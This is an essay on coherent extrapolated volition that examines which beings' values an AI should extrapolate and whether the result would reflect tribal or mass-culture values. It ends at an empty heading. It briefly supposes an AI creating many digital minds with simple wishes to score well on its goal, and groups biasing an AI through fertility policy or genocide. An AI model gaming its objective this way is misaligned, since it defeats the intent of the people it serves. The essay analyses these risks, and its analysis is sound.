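# Whose values to extrapolate, and whether extrapolation would end in tribal or popular-culture values

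## What it means to extrapolate human values

Extrapolating a person's values means working out what that person would want if they knew more, had more time to think, and better understood their own motives. Philosophers have used the idea since the nineteenth century to say what is good for someone. It entered the debate about artificial intelligence because of a worry that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, might do exactly what people told it to do, when people often ask for things they later regret. Some writers therefore want such a machine to act on people's extrapolated values instead.

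The best-known proposal of this sort is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligence should do if its builders could give it any goal. He answered that it should act on humankind's extrapolated wishes where they agree with one another. He left aside the hardest engineering and expected parts of the essay to be out of date within weeks.

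An obvious fear is that a machine extrapolating what people care about would carry forward their tribal and popular-culture values. Tribal values here are loyalty to one's own group with less concern for outsiders, or hostility to them, and not the values of any tribal people. Popular-culture values are the ones an observer would infer from what most people watch, buy, share and click on. Whether CEV would end in either depends a good deal on what "extrapolate" means.

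### Fred, the diamond and Steve

Yudkowsky starts with an example in which Fred chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose with better knowledge and more thought. He argues that handing Fred box A would not really help him, because Fred wanted it only as a way of getting the diamond and would predictably wish he had chosen box B.

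Hardly anyone would object to this, since the improved Fred differs from the real one by a single fact. People often make such adjustments for their friends. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on a reference site that carries later versions of Yudkowsky's ideas, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator contains only lemonade, so you bring lemonade instead.

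In the harder case, Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve. His stated reason is that Steve hurts people and needs stopping. Yudkowsky imagines an observer who can look inside Fred's mind and sees that Fred hates Steve and that the stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that nobody should kill out of hatred, and he hopes to become someone who hates no one. The observer predicts that this hope will grow stronger over the years, even after Fred drops the myths he first attached it to. The observer also predicts that if Fred's hatred shrank, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

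The result depends heavily on the details he chose. This Fred already disapproves of hatred and wants to be rid of it, so the extrapolation can build on a wish he already has. If Fred instead thought it his duty to hate Steve's whole family, and admired people who did it better, nothing in the example shows that he would change his mind. In two milder examples from Arbital, the hostility likewise rests on something the person would admit was a mistake. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets gives it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of goodness, sees a printout of their own emotions and finds bitterness towards the people who wear them.

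### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky's definition, which he calls poetic, is compressed. It describes what humanity would wish for under several conditions, each with a different purpose.

"Knew more" covers the diamond. It replaces false beliefs with true ones and leaves the person's aims alone.

The "thought faster" clause adds conclusions that people haven't yet reached but could from what they already know. Yudkowsky's example is a person who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but with another week of thought would see a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. He extends the clause to include thinking better as well as faster.

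The clause "were more the people we wished we were" deals with Steve's case. People have desires they would rather not have, and this condition allows the extrapolation to discount them. The clause doesn't specify which emotions are good or bad. If the extrapolation favors compassion over hatred, that is because the people whose values are extrapolated judge them that way. Yudkowsky uses "human" for what people are and "humane" for what, being human, they wish they were.

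"Had grown up farther together" means that the extrapolation has to model people talking, arguing and influencing one another, because someone who reflected alone in a padded cell would become a strange guide to what humanity wants. Yudkowsky wants this for accuracy, and also because he thinks social life helps to make people nicer. He mentions popular culture under the same clause, writing that CEV may exclude some of the ways ideas spread as not worth extrapolating, and so not search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. He can only hope for this, because growing up together also exposes people to propaganda, fashion and rivalry, and the clause alone does not separate those influences from the good ones.

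The definition then limits the AI to acting "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", meaning that different starting values or routes of reflection lead to the same values. Where humanity's course depends on choices that it has not yet made and that nobody can predict, the AI should keep the options open. It should also act only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere", meaning that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and no strong disagreement offsets them. Coherence depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a firm wish held by a tenth of humanity might offset a weak and confused preference held by six tenths. How to weigh wishes is a separate problem.

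The last two phrases of the definition concern how the procedure itself should work. People's wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the procedure first determines which of their desires they would want it to count. The wishes should also be "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", by which Yudkowsky means that the procedure may rewrite or replace itself.

He imagines a machine doing this with a detailed model of each mind. The machine would add knowledge to the model, let it think for a year, and see what its opinions were after fifty years of growing up. The answers need not be exact for any one person. It might be enough to say with 99 percent confidence that between 78 and 82 percent of humanity would agree on a proposition.

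### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and he calls them ad hoc.

Spread is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is. If the best possible prediction is a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas is spread out. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B after one sentence of explanation, so the distance is short. His volition to spare Steve is at medium distance, because he might need a long argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, the present person would find the wish incomprehensible.

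When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question pending and call a programmer, or else shut down safely, instead of guessing.

He recognized that distance raises a political problem. Between humans, he says, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Humans predict each other badly and enjoy meddling too much. He thinks a superintelligence calls for different precautions, so he allows it to extrapolate further. But the further it extrapolates, the less the person can check the result, and the harder it would be to notice if somebody else's values had influenced it.

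### Why the proposal is only a first step

Yudkowsky meant CEV as an initial dynamic rather than a plan for governing the future. It is the first procedure the AI runs, and it may then replace itself with a better one. He uses "dynamic" for whatever turns knowledge about people into an estimate of their volition. The initial dynamic in effect estimates what humanity would want to run next, which might be a constitution, a legislature, or an AI that does not extrapolate volitions at all.

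His reason is that the programmers will get things wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Greeks who suspected they could be mistaken would have needed a way to let later, better judgment overrule them. For the same reason, Yudkowsky leaves even attractive ideas, such as a small set of background rules that everyone could learn, out of the first procedure. These ideas are guesses, and removing them would be harder than adding them later. While finishing the essay, he decided that his own rules about coherence and influence might also be guesses, and he loosened them.

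This does not make the starting point neutral. Somebody has to write a first procedure good enough to answer very hard questions, and Yudkowsky concedes that different satisfactory first procedures might lead to different final ones. Arbital also calls CEV far too hard for anyone's first superintelligence. On that account, CEV would come after a more limited system has dealt with the immediate dangers.

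### Older versions of the idea

crazy88, co-author of a 2012 essay on the forum LessWrong, traces the ancestry of CEV back to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In 1874 Sidgwick considered the view that a person's future good is what they would now desire if they foresaw all the consequences of their choices. John Rawls and John Harsanyi later gave versions of their own. Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it survives full exposure to the relevant facts and to logic.

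Peter Railton's 1986 version, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton, 2003), is among the clearest. Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place. The answer is clear fluids. Asking what the informed self would advise, rather than what he would want for himself, avoids a problem that crazy88 points out. A person going to the cinema has good reason to look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of that person wouldn't bother, because they would already know them.

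Roderick Firth, in 1952, wanted to explain what moral claims mean by appealing to the reactions of an ideal observer, meaning any observer who knew all the non-moral facts. This observer is not an improved version of any actual person. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, returns to an earlier and more human figure, Adam Smith's impartial spectator, and finds a problem that bears directly on tribal values. A spectator formed within one society may apply its standards fairly, with full knowledge of the facts, and still count only some people as people. For example, a spectator formed among slaveholders may take "all concerned" to mean all the slaveholders. Ben-Moshe's solution is to add a second, universal spectator who considers everyone an action affects.

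In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value. He says this definition needs to specify, among other things, who "we" are.

CEV differs from most of these theories mainly in being collective. Railton can say what is good for Lonnie without considering anyone else, and he expects people's interests to overlap only as far as the people and their situations are alike. CEV needs overlap among billions of people before it does anything. It is also a method for finding out what people value, whereas most of the older theories define what value is. This may weaken the standard objections to ideal-advisor theories, such as that several improved versions of one person would give conflicting advice, because, as crazy88 argues, a method can tolerate some error that would invalidate a definition.

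### Four possible outcomes

The extrapolation might end in agreement on something good, as Yudkowsky hopes. He expects much disagreement to come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning and impulses that people would disown, which the clauses are meant to reduce.

Extrapolation might end in agreement on something narrow or cruel. Yudkowsky considers a world in which only 20 percent of people turn out to care about being nice. The other 80 percent would not vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He calls this "a real possibility" but still declines to write a bill of rights into the first procedure. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", so if idealised humanity endorsed some kindly deception, the AI would deceive. The paper instead proposes a floor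 of honesty, competence and lawfulness that extrapolated wishes could not override. A floor would block some bad results, but it would also fix part of the answer in advance, which Yudkowsky set out to avoid. The outcome could also be narrow without being cruel, since a future arranged around whatever most people found entertaining could hurt nobody and still leave out most of what anyone values.

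Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and says that in that case the AI must not force an answer. Arbital treats partial disagreement as normal. If people agree that they do not want a machine to turn them into paperclips but never agree on pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. Recent papers go further in doubting that human values would cohere. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) rejects the idea that there is a single set of human values to discover, and focuses instead on how people can live together. These doubts have little force against the paperclip example, which requires so little agreement. They matter much more if CEV is supposed to settle how people should live.

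The result might also be presented as what humanity wants when it reflects only one group, such as the programmers, the funders or the people who left the most data behind. Yudkowsky discusses programmers who write their own standards of wisdom and kindness into a search for humanity's best people, and calls this "taking over the world by proxy". This outcome may be the hardest to detect, because a procedure that drew on only one group would probably find plenty of coherence.

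### The order of the work

Carrying out the proposal takes five steps, and a mistake at any of them can produce a narrow result.

1. Choose the extrapolation base, the set of beings whose values go in. CEV starts from all living humans.
2. Find evidence of what they value. Yudkowsky imagines a complete readout of each brain. Anything short of that relies on proxies, measurable things such as viewing figures that stand in for the values themselves.
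3. Extrapolate, by working out what those beings would want if they knew more, thought better and had grown up farther together.
4. Combine the extrapolated wishes, and decide what to do where they conflict.
5. Check the result before the AI acts on it irreversibly, without letting the checkers swap in an answer they like better.

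## Which beings count: the living, the dead, the unborn, infants and animals

CEV's extrapolation base is all living humans, including newborn babies, people with advanced dementia and members of tribes who have never heard of a computer. It leaves out the dead, everyone not yet born and all other animals. A mistake in choosing the base may be harder to correct than a mistake at any later step, because the beings left out have no say in correcting it.

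Yudkowsky has two reasons for drawing the line there. He wants the programmers not to be "jerks", by which he roughly means people who use their position to favour themselves. He also wants to avoid a fight over who builds the machine, and he thinks people will cooperate more readily if they can see in advance that everyone's wishes will be included. To help with this, the line should be a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without bargaining because it stands out. Arbital takes "the people who are still alive" to be that point.

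A commenter on the same page isn't convinced, and imagines people arguing for giving equal weight to every creature an AI could plausibly extrapolate, every human who has ever lived, or the people who would have lived in future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these choices is obvious enough to end the argument.

The choice bears on whether extrapolation would end in tribal values. People who want animals or future generations in the base think "all living humans" is a group like Ben-Moshe's slaveholders, whose members may be fair to one another and brutal to everyone else.

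### Why the AI cannot choose the class itself

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an AI's builders cannot leave it to decide which beings count, even if it is much smarter than they are. He uses "standing" for having one's ethical views count in the process, and separates it from measurement (finding out what those views are) and aggregation (combining them). The process can include the question of who ought to have standing, but how that question is handled depends on who had standing at the start. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

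Yudkowsky accepts most of this. He would let the majority of extrapolated humans decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. He also concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He and Baum disagree about how much harm the first decision can do if later rounds can revise it.

Women's suffrage is somewhat reassuring, because men did eventually extend the vote to women. But they took a very long time, and an AI that could reshape the world in the meantime might do a lot of damage before the second round. Revision can also narrow the class of those who count. For example, the selfish 80 percent in Yudkowsky's scenario might rewrite the procedure to include only themselves.

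### Living people with no political voice

Uncontacted peoples, very young children and cryonics patients can't support or oppose an AI project, but Yudkowsky includes them in the extrapolation anyway. Ignoring powerless people who are alive seems to him a good deal more jerkish than ignoring those who are dead. They will also be present in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if the programmers left them out, and every exception complicates the rule for who counts.

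Uncontacted peoples are a useful test because they are so far from being able to consider the question. In his essay, Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer from a fictional people who have never heard of artificial intelligence. Fred would need years of education before he could say what a friendly AI's code should look like, and different possible Freds would end up with different answers. But the present Fred already has relevant wishes. He would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

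So the extrapolation can probably count Fred's objections to disaster quite reliably, but it may be less reliable about his positive plans. Everything the model of Fred learns in order to form an opinion comes from outside his society. If most of it comes from one civilisation, his extrapolated wish may repeat what that civilisation wants and leave out much of what he values.

Cryonics patients are people whose bodies or brains an organisation has stored at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. The argument for including them is that someone who can be revived is closer to a patient in a coma than to a corpse. Yudkowsky includes only those who are retrievable, "if any". Whether a patient is retrievable depends on what the AI turns out to be able to do, so the programmers would have to define the group without knowing who is in it.

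Baum also asks whether to include people whom nearly everyone would like to leave out, such as serial killers. Some democracies bar convicted felons from voting, and including people with evil preferences could ruin the result if they made up a large part of humanity. But somebody would have to define who is too antisocial to count, and Baum cites the historian Michel Foucault on how much ideas of madness have changed over the centuries. CEV has no character test and relies on the extrapolation to deal with cruelty. This is a risk, but one group could easily use a character test against another.

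### Infants and people with severe cognitive impairment

Children are the largest group of living humans who cannot vote. About a quarter of the world's population was under 15 when Baum wrote, and he thinks leaving them out is arguably unfair in itself. It could also bias the result, since young people are generally more accepting of gay and transgender people, for example, than their elders. He expects the harm to be limited as long as parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children.

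Including infants in the extrapolation could have strange results. Yudkowsky raised this problem when explaining why he would not simply give each person an AI that acts on that person's own volition. Extrapolating only what is in a six-month-old's mind would add knowledge and thinking power, but not a wish to become an adult, because a baby that age has no such wish. He says the idea that infants are meant to become adults comes from genes and human parents. A literal extrapolation might therefore turn the baby into what he calls a "super-infant", a powerful mind that had never grown into anything an adult would recognise.

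Yudkowsky has the same worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. Extrapolated alone, they might lack the moral and social complexity to want rescue as most other people would understand it. A collective procedure helps because it also counts what everyone else wants for them. He suggests that humanity might require some minds to develop before they choose their own direction, so that a six-year-old, for example, would first have to reach eighteen. He admits that a later civilisation might see nothing wrong with super-infants and ask who he was to judge. But an individual procedure would settle the question in advance, and he thinks it would be following "philosophy off a cliff" to wrench infants off their course to becoming human.

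This protects babies from a bad outcome but does not explain how a baby contributes to the decision. To work out what an infant would think as an adult, the AI has to model an upbringing, and a baby will probably take on much of the outlook of whatever religion or country it grows up in. If the AI models the baby's actual family, groups with many children get extra influence through them. If it models some ideal upbringing, the person who defines the ideal gets that influence instead. The AI could model many different upbringings and look for what they have in common, but on contested questions the results would vary too much for the AI to act on. Infants would in effect abstain on those questions while still counting towards simple things such as not being in pain, which seems tolerable.

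A patient with Alzheimer's disease once had adult values that the AI could extrapolate from, but it would have to prefer the patient's past self to the present one. Someone with a profound cognitive impairment from birth has no earlier adult self and will not grow into one in the ordinary way. That person is included in the base because they are a living human, not because of any mental capacity, which makes it harder to exclude a chimpanzee for lacking a mental capacity.

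### The dead

Among the excluded groups, the dead have wishes most like those of the living. Some of them also contributed to the project. Arbital mentions the physicist Leo Szilard and I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote in the 1960s about machines more intelligent than people.

Yudkowsky replies that the living are a simple group that includes everyone in the current political process. If a large majority of extrapolated people think it would be kind or just to extrapolate Szilard too, the AI can do so later. He adds that Szilard, being dead, can't object if the programmers leave him out at the start.

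This is correct as a point about avoiding fights, but avoiding fights has little to do with fairness. An uncontacted tribe won't rebuke the programmers either, yet Yudkowsky includes it out of decency and because its members will live in the future that the AI makes. The best reason for leaving out the dead is probably that they won't live in that future unless the AI finds a way to bring them back.

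Another argument against including the dead is that they greatly outnumber the living, and many of them lived in societies that took slavery or the subjection of women for granted. If everyone were weighted equally, the values of the dead would dominate the starting point. This would do little harm if extrapolation reliably corrected values like these, but if it corrected them only partly, more of them would survive than if only the living were included. Most of the dead also left no record that an AI could extrapolate from.

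### Future people

Future people have a stronger claim than the dead, since they will live with the result. Baum thinks the stakes for them are hard to exaggerate. Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years and other parts of the universe for much longer, so future people could vastly outnumber those alive now. Psychologists typically find that people value future events less than present ones, and some philosophers have held that future generations have no value at all. If only the present generation has standing, Baum expects the AI to give later ones little consideration. It might, for instance, let people today use up resources and leave their descendants with the pollution.

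Yudkowsky also cares about what he calls trillions or quadrillions of lives. But he thinks the people alive now carry the "seed complexity" from which later values will grow, and that at least some of the key decisions are rightly theirs. CEV is supposed to anticipate what later generations would predictably regret. This is a reasonable answer to Baum's example, because someone who knew more and thought longer would presumably foresee the pollution. But more knowledge would not turn present people into future ones, so the answer is weaker where their interests really conflict.

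Directly including future people in the base creates another problem, because which people will exist depends on what the AI does. An AI told to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts could create vast numbers of digital minds with one simple wish each, grant the wishes, and score extremely well. Supporters of a wider base propose counting new beings only once they exist. The existing beings then decide whom to create, knowing that each newcomer will have a share. This stops the AI from choosing whose values it has to satisfy, but a faction could still want many children, or many copies, who agree with it.

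People could try something similar before the AI runs. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people might manipulate a whole society's values to bias an AI that learns from them. GCRI, the institute where he works, gives fertility policy and genocide as ways to change the society itself. A rule that counts whoever is alive when the AI runs gives a group a reason to increase its own numbers and reduce its enemies' numbers before then.

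### Mammals, and three answers for leaving them out

The argument for including other mammals is that the AI's decisions will affect them, many can plainly suffer, and humans have a poor record of looking after their interests. Yudkowsky does not dismiss this argument. His essay lists "keeping chimpanzees in cages" among common practices that people may one day see as crimes. On Arbital, he gives three answers to the proposal to include mammals in the base.

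Yudkowsky first argues that mammals may not matter in the way their defenders think, in which case putting them in the base would make that mistake permanent. If they do matter, humans who knew more and thought longer would predictably come to see it, and the AI would then protect animals even if they were not in the base. If extrapolated humans would not come to see it, then on his account of what "right" means, protecting animals unconditionally was never right.

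He also thinks that caring about an animal's welfare is different from letting its extrapolated wishes help determine how the world is run. Nobody knows what a much more intelligent and better informed shrew would want. In Arbital's example, the animals outvote the humans and choose a world in which they rule as God-Emperors over other, suffering animals.

His remaining answer is again about avoiding a fight. Some people care about animals and others don't, and the programmers have no special reason to favour the people who do. Those who care can use part of their influence to protect animals. Since strength of feeling counts, Arbital predicts that a small group strongly opposed to cruelty would win against a majority that gains little from it. Animals don't sponsor the project, allow it to proceed or get angry about being left out, so they are not part of the natural agreement.

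Arbital itself points out that the answers about error and alien wishes would work just as well for programmers who wanted to extrapolate only themselves. They could say that if it is right to include everyone else, their own extrapolated wishes will reveal it, and that other people's extrapolated wishes might contain something horrible. A male electorate could have made both points against women. So the case against including mammals rests almost entirely on the simple boundary and the wish to avoid a fight.

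This argument excludes animals because they lack the power to organise, object or build a rival machine. It may well be sound advice for programmers who need billions of people to accept their project, because a base that gave cattle the same weight as people would meet furious opposition. But it gives no reason to think that the outcome will be fair to cattle, and it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's reasons for including uncontacted tribes. Excluding animals also leaves their protection to the people who care about them, who then have less influence left for anything else.

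### The sentientist alternative

Some critics would replace CEV with a sentientist version, which extrapolates the wishes of all sentient beings (those that can have good or bad experiences). The AI would aim at what they would agree on if they could think for much longer and under better conditions. This group would include humans, wild and domesticated animals, and any digital minds that can feel, and new beings would join as they came into existence. A being would be included if there were a more than negligible chance that it was sentient.

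Supporters compare ordinary CEV with a version that extrapolates only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. On reflection, those men might care about women as much as about themselves, but hardly anyone would accept that version in the hope that they would if a wider one were available. Supporters think the hope is weaker still for animals, because people tend to care more about beings who are close and similar to them, and because factory farming already shows how humans treat animals when very little is at stake for the humans.

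The comparison is a good one, but farming is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows what people decide now and CEV is about their volition. Many people who eat factory-farmed meat might be appalled by it after the kind of reflection Yudkowsky describes, or they might not, and there is currently no way to find out. Supporters of the sentientist version think even a modest chance that extrapolated humans would remain indifferent is enough to justify it, because they expect the results of indifference to be so bad. A civilisation that spread wild animals to other planets, or ran huge numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer, could produce far more suffering than Earth ever has. Digital minds would be especially at risk, since they may be easy to copy and it may be hard to tell whether they are in pain.

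Supporters answer Yudkowsky's worry about alien wishes by saying that the victims would be in the base too. A predator might, after extrapolation, want to hunt, but its prey would strongly want not to be hunted, and few wishes are stronger than the wish to escape extreme suffering. This answers the fear of a cruel result fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the fear of a merely strange one, in which nobody suffers but very little of what humans value remains.

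Even the supporters don't go as far as recommending that anyone build it. Including more beings might provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off. An AI designed to care about digital minds might create many of them and then misjudge their suffering. A design mistake might also reverse the goal, so that the AI pursued the opposite of what all those beings want, which would be worse the better the intended goal was.

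Animals' values are also hard to measure. Animals can't answer questionnaires, and Baum notes that a designer who observes their behaviour or scans their brains must still make sweeping assumptions about what the results mean. For beings that cannot be measured at all, such as future people, he thinks the only option may be a proxy, a person who speaks on their behalf. Someone then has to choose that person. If the absent beings are numerous, their proxy could have more influence than all living humans together, which would give any group a strong reason to want one of its own members chosen.

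### All sapient beings, and minds that can be copied

A still wider class would include every sapient being, roughly every being capable of intelligent thought, wherever it exists. The argument for including them all is that a mind's location or species shouldn't decide whether its wishes count. Arbital considers an extreme version, in which a superintelligence includes all the sapient beings it suspects to exist across a multiverse. Yudkowsky replies that many of them might have extrapolated wishes as alien as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose young eat other insects alive. He adds that extrapolated humans can always include these beings later if that is a good idea, and that beings who are left out are not here to withdraw their political support.

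This is convincing for distant aliens, about whom nobody knows anything, but less so for sapient beings that people might build. Baum discusses AIs that themselves deserve standing. They could quickly outnumber humans, since anyone with enough computers could copy them, and unlike bacteria they could be at least as intelligent as humans. Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to exclude them merely for fear of losing the vote, and compares that with the white minority's exclusion of the black majority in apartheid South Africa. But including them might mean giving them control. He also cites a proposal to avoid the dilemma by never building machines that deserve standing, and notes that this could mean giving up some of the most capable machines.

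### The boundary problem in democratic theory

Political theorists met the same circularity long before anyone applied it to AI. A democracy can't vote on who its people are until someone has decided who may take part in that vote. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question. Frederick Whelan named it the "boundary problem" in 1983 and concluded that democratic theory could not solve it, since voting cannot settle "the logically prior matter of the constitution of the group". The philosopher Robert Goodin calls it the problem of constituting the demos, or people.

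Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* illustrates the problem with Northern Ireland. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland held referendums on the Good Friday Agreement, while the UK government represented the citizens of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would regard those borders as gerrymandered. Both could be sincere democrats, and a referendum on which referendum to hold would only have raised the same dispute about who should vote in it.

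Theorists have proposed several principles for deciding who gets a say. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes the two leading ones. The all-affected principle gives a say to all and only those whom a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle to all and only those who are subject to it.

Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, defends the all-affected principle with an example. Suppose the United States wants to resume atmospheric nuclear tests, either over Nevada, where the fallout would harm only Americans, or near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it only to Mexicans. If only Americans vote, they will probably choose the border, and nobody can object if existing state boundaries determine who may vote. The all-affected principle would give the Mexicans in the fallout's path a vote too.

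Whelan objected that the principle starts a regress, because the voters would first have to decide who is affected, and somebody would have to decide who may vote on that. Arrhenius thinks this confuses two questions. Who is affected is a matter of fact and theory, which people can work out without a vote by studying interests and the consequences of each option. He also distinguishes an ideal from a practical method. Nobody could assemble a new electorate for every decision, but people can still use the principle to judge which arrangements come closer to being fair. He adds that the regress has an obvious end, "when everybody is included".

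This answer works fairly well for a nation, but it helps less with CEV, where the dispute is about who belongs to "everybody". Still, if the right class is a matter of fact and argument, as Arrhenius's reply suggests, the programmers can't excuse their choice by saying that any choice would have been arbitrary.

The all-subjected principle is narrower, at least if "subjected" means legally bound. Arrhenius objects that Danes are not bound by Swedish rules on nuclear plants, but would justifiably want a say about a plant just across the water from Copenhagen. Other theorists count anyone under a state's coercive power as subjected to it. Some conclude from either principle that states should give votes to foreigners far outside their borders.

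A superintelligence would have power over every being within its reach, so there would be little difference between affecting a being and ruling it. The all-affected principle would then clearly cover farm animals and future people. The all-subjected principle would cover them too if being under the AI's power is enough to count as subjection. If subjection instead requires the ability to understand and follow rules, the principle excludes cows, but also newborn babies. Neither principle yields Yudkowsky's class of all living humans and nobody else.

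Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, would weight each person's vote only by how much the decision affects that person's interests. Extended to animals, this would give hens great weight on the design of cages and none on the choice of a national anthem, which seems sensible. But CEV begins with a single question, what should run next, and that affects nearly everyone in nearly every way.

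In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, David Miller finds both leading principles unsatisfactory. He argues that theorists have concentrated too much on who belongs to the deciding body, and should settle at the same time where its decisions apply and which issues it may decide. This is harder for CEV than for any state, because CEV's decisions could apply everywhere and to anything. An AI that did only a few agreed things, such as preventing extinction, would give the excluded less to fear, but it would also leave them in their present conditions, so battery hens would stay in cages.

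### An example in which the class reverses the result

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 8 billion humans and 24 billion farmed animals. Suppose also that after extrapolation 90 percent of humans would still mildly prefer to keep factory farms, while the other 10 percent and all the animals would want to end them. The table adds up the wishes on each side, in billions, under different rules.

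| Whose wishes count | Keep the farms | End the farms |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only, equal weight | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Humans only, opponents' wishes ten times as strong | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Humans and animals, equal weight | 7.2 | 24.8 |
| Humans and animals, each animal at a tenth of a human's weight | 7.2 | 3.2 |

With humans alone and equal weights, the farms stay by nine to one. Adding the animals reverses the result by more than three to one, though no human has changed their mind. The result also depends on how much each being counts. If the human opponents feel strongly enough, they win without the animals, which is the outcome Arbital predicts. With equal weights among humans, the animals reverse the result only if each has at least a little over a quarter of a human's weight, since 24 billion animals have to make up a gap of 6.4 billion.

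CEV also needs more than a majority. If the animals were included at full weight, 77.5 percent of the base would want the farms to end. But if the other 22.5 percent objected firmly enough, the AI might find no coherence and leave the matter alone. The farms would then stay open, because humans already run them. Including the animals would therefore protect them only if the designers gave them enough weight to produce agreement on ending the farms.

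The same numbers would apply to questions on which most people would side with the humans. If the extrapolated wishes of 24 billion animals favoured turning cities into pasture, equal weighting would give them three quarters of the total. If the base also included insects, human wishes would count for almost nothing at equal weights, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on what fraction of a person the designers thought an insect was worth.

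## Everyone, or a chosen few

The builders could also extrapolate the values of only some people. If most people's values are tribal or come from mass entertainment, it may seem safer to choose people with better ones. Phlebas (2011), a LessWrong contributor, defends this idea in *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* and proposes choosing the living winners of the Nobel Prizes in science.

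Phlebas considers four designs: extrapolating everyone together, each person separately, one person alone, or a chosen group. Separate extrapolations are a bad starting point because nobody could later rewrite the overall procedure without overriding someone's volition. A single person might be a psychopath, and giving that person more knowledge might not help. A larger group reduces that danger, and Phlebas thinks it need not include all of humanity.

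### The case for Nobel laureates

Phlebas compares laureates with humanity as a whole on six criteria, one of which is how obvious the choice is. Phlebas grants that everyone alive is the most obvious base, but laureates were the first smaller group that came to mind, and they seemed politically neutral, at least without the Peace Prize winners. Choosing the programmers themselves would look too arbitrary.

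Extrapolating only the laureates would be far more practical. Builders who could scan one brain in detail might still be unable to afford seven billion scans, and some people would refuse. A failed attempt would also do less harm. If the extrapolation found nothing coherent and shut down, the builders would have wasted money and some distinguished people's time. If they had severely disrupted the world's economy and politics to scan everyone, people would be much less willing to let them try again.

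On safety, Phlebas considers Yudkowsky's scenario in which most people turn out not to care about being nice. A small group could fall under the influence of one person or ideology, but Phlebas still expects laureates to be nicer than average, because devoting a life to science takes a certain character. They might also care more about digital minds that don't exist yet and so have no say.

The criterion closest to the fear about popular culture is the quality of the result. CEV acts on wishes that many people share, so Phlebas worries that it would lose rarer ones, such as taking joy in the real world as science describes it. The worst outcome here would be ignoble rather than evil, such as "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel pleasure and do nothing else. More knowledge and longer thought might bring everybody's tastes to the same high level, but this depends on the programmers getting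 the extrapolation right. Phlebas sees refined starting values as insurance in case they don't.

The AI should also be more likely to find something to act on in the laureates' values, because similar people contradict one another less. Phlebas thinks any extra difficulty is dangerous, since it gives careless builders more time to finish a harmful AI first.

Fairness is the last criterion, and Phlebas gives it very little weight. Phlebas argues that leaving most people out of the first procedure is "a drop in the ocean" compared with the joy and suffering at stake, and that the procedure might include them later anyway. The argument relies on a LessWrong slogan, "shut up and multiply", which means estimating the consequences and acting on the estimate even when it feels wrong.

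Any group of like-minded people would give a clear signal, including a group of fanatics, so clarity is no evidence that the AI has found what humanity wants. Choosing a small group may also make tribal values worse. Phlebas accepts Yudkowsky's point that Indian and Pakistani hatred would probably cancel out in a base that included both countries, but nothing would cancel a prejudice that all the members of a small group shared. A universal base would, however, reinforce tastes that most of humanity shares. So choosing a few cultivated people might reduce the influence of popular culture while increasing the risk of narrow group values.

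### Scientific success and moral character

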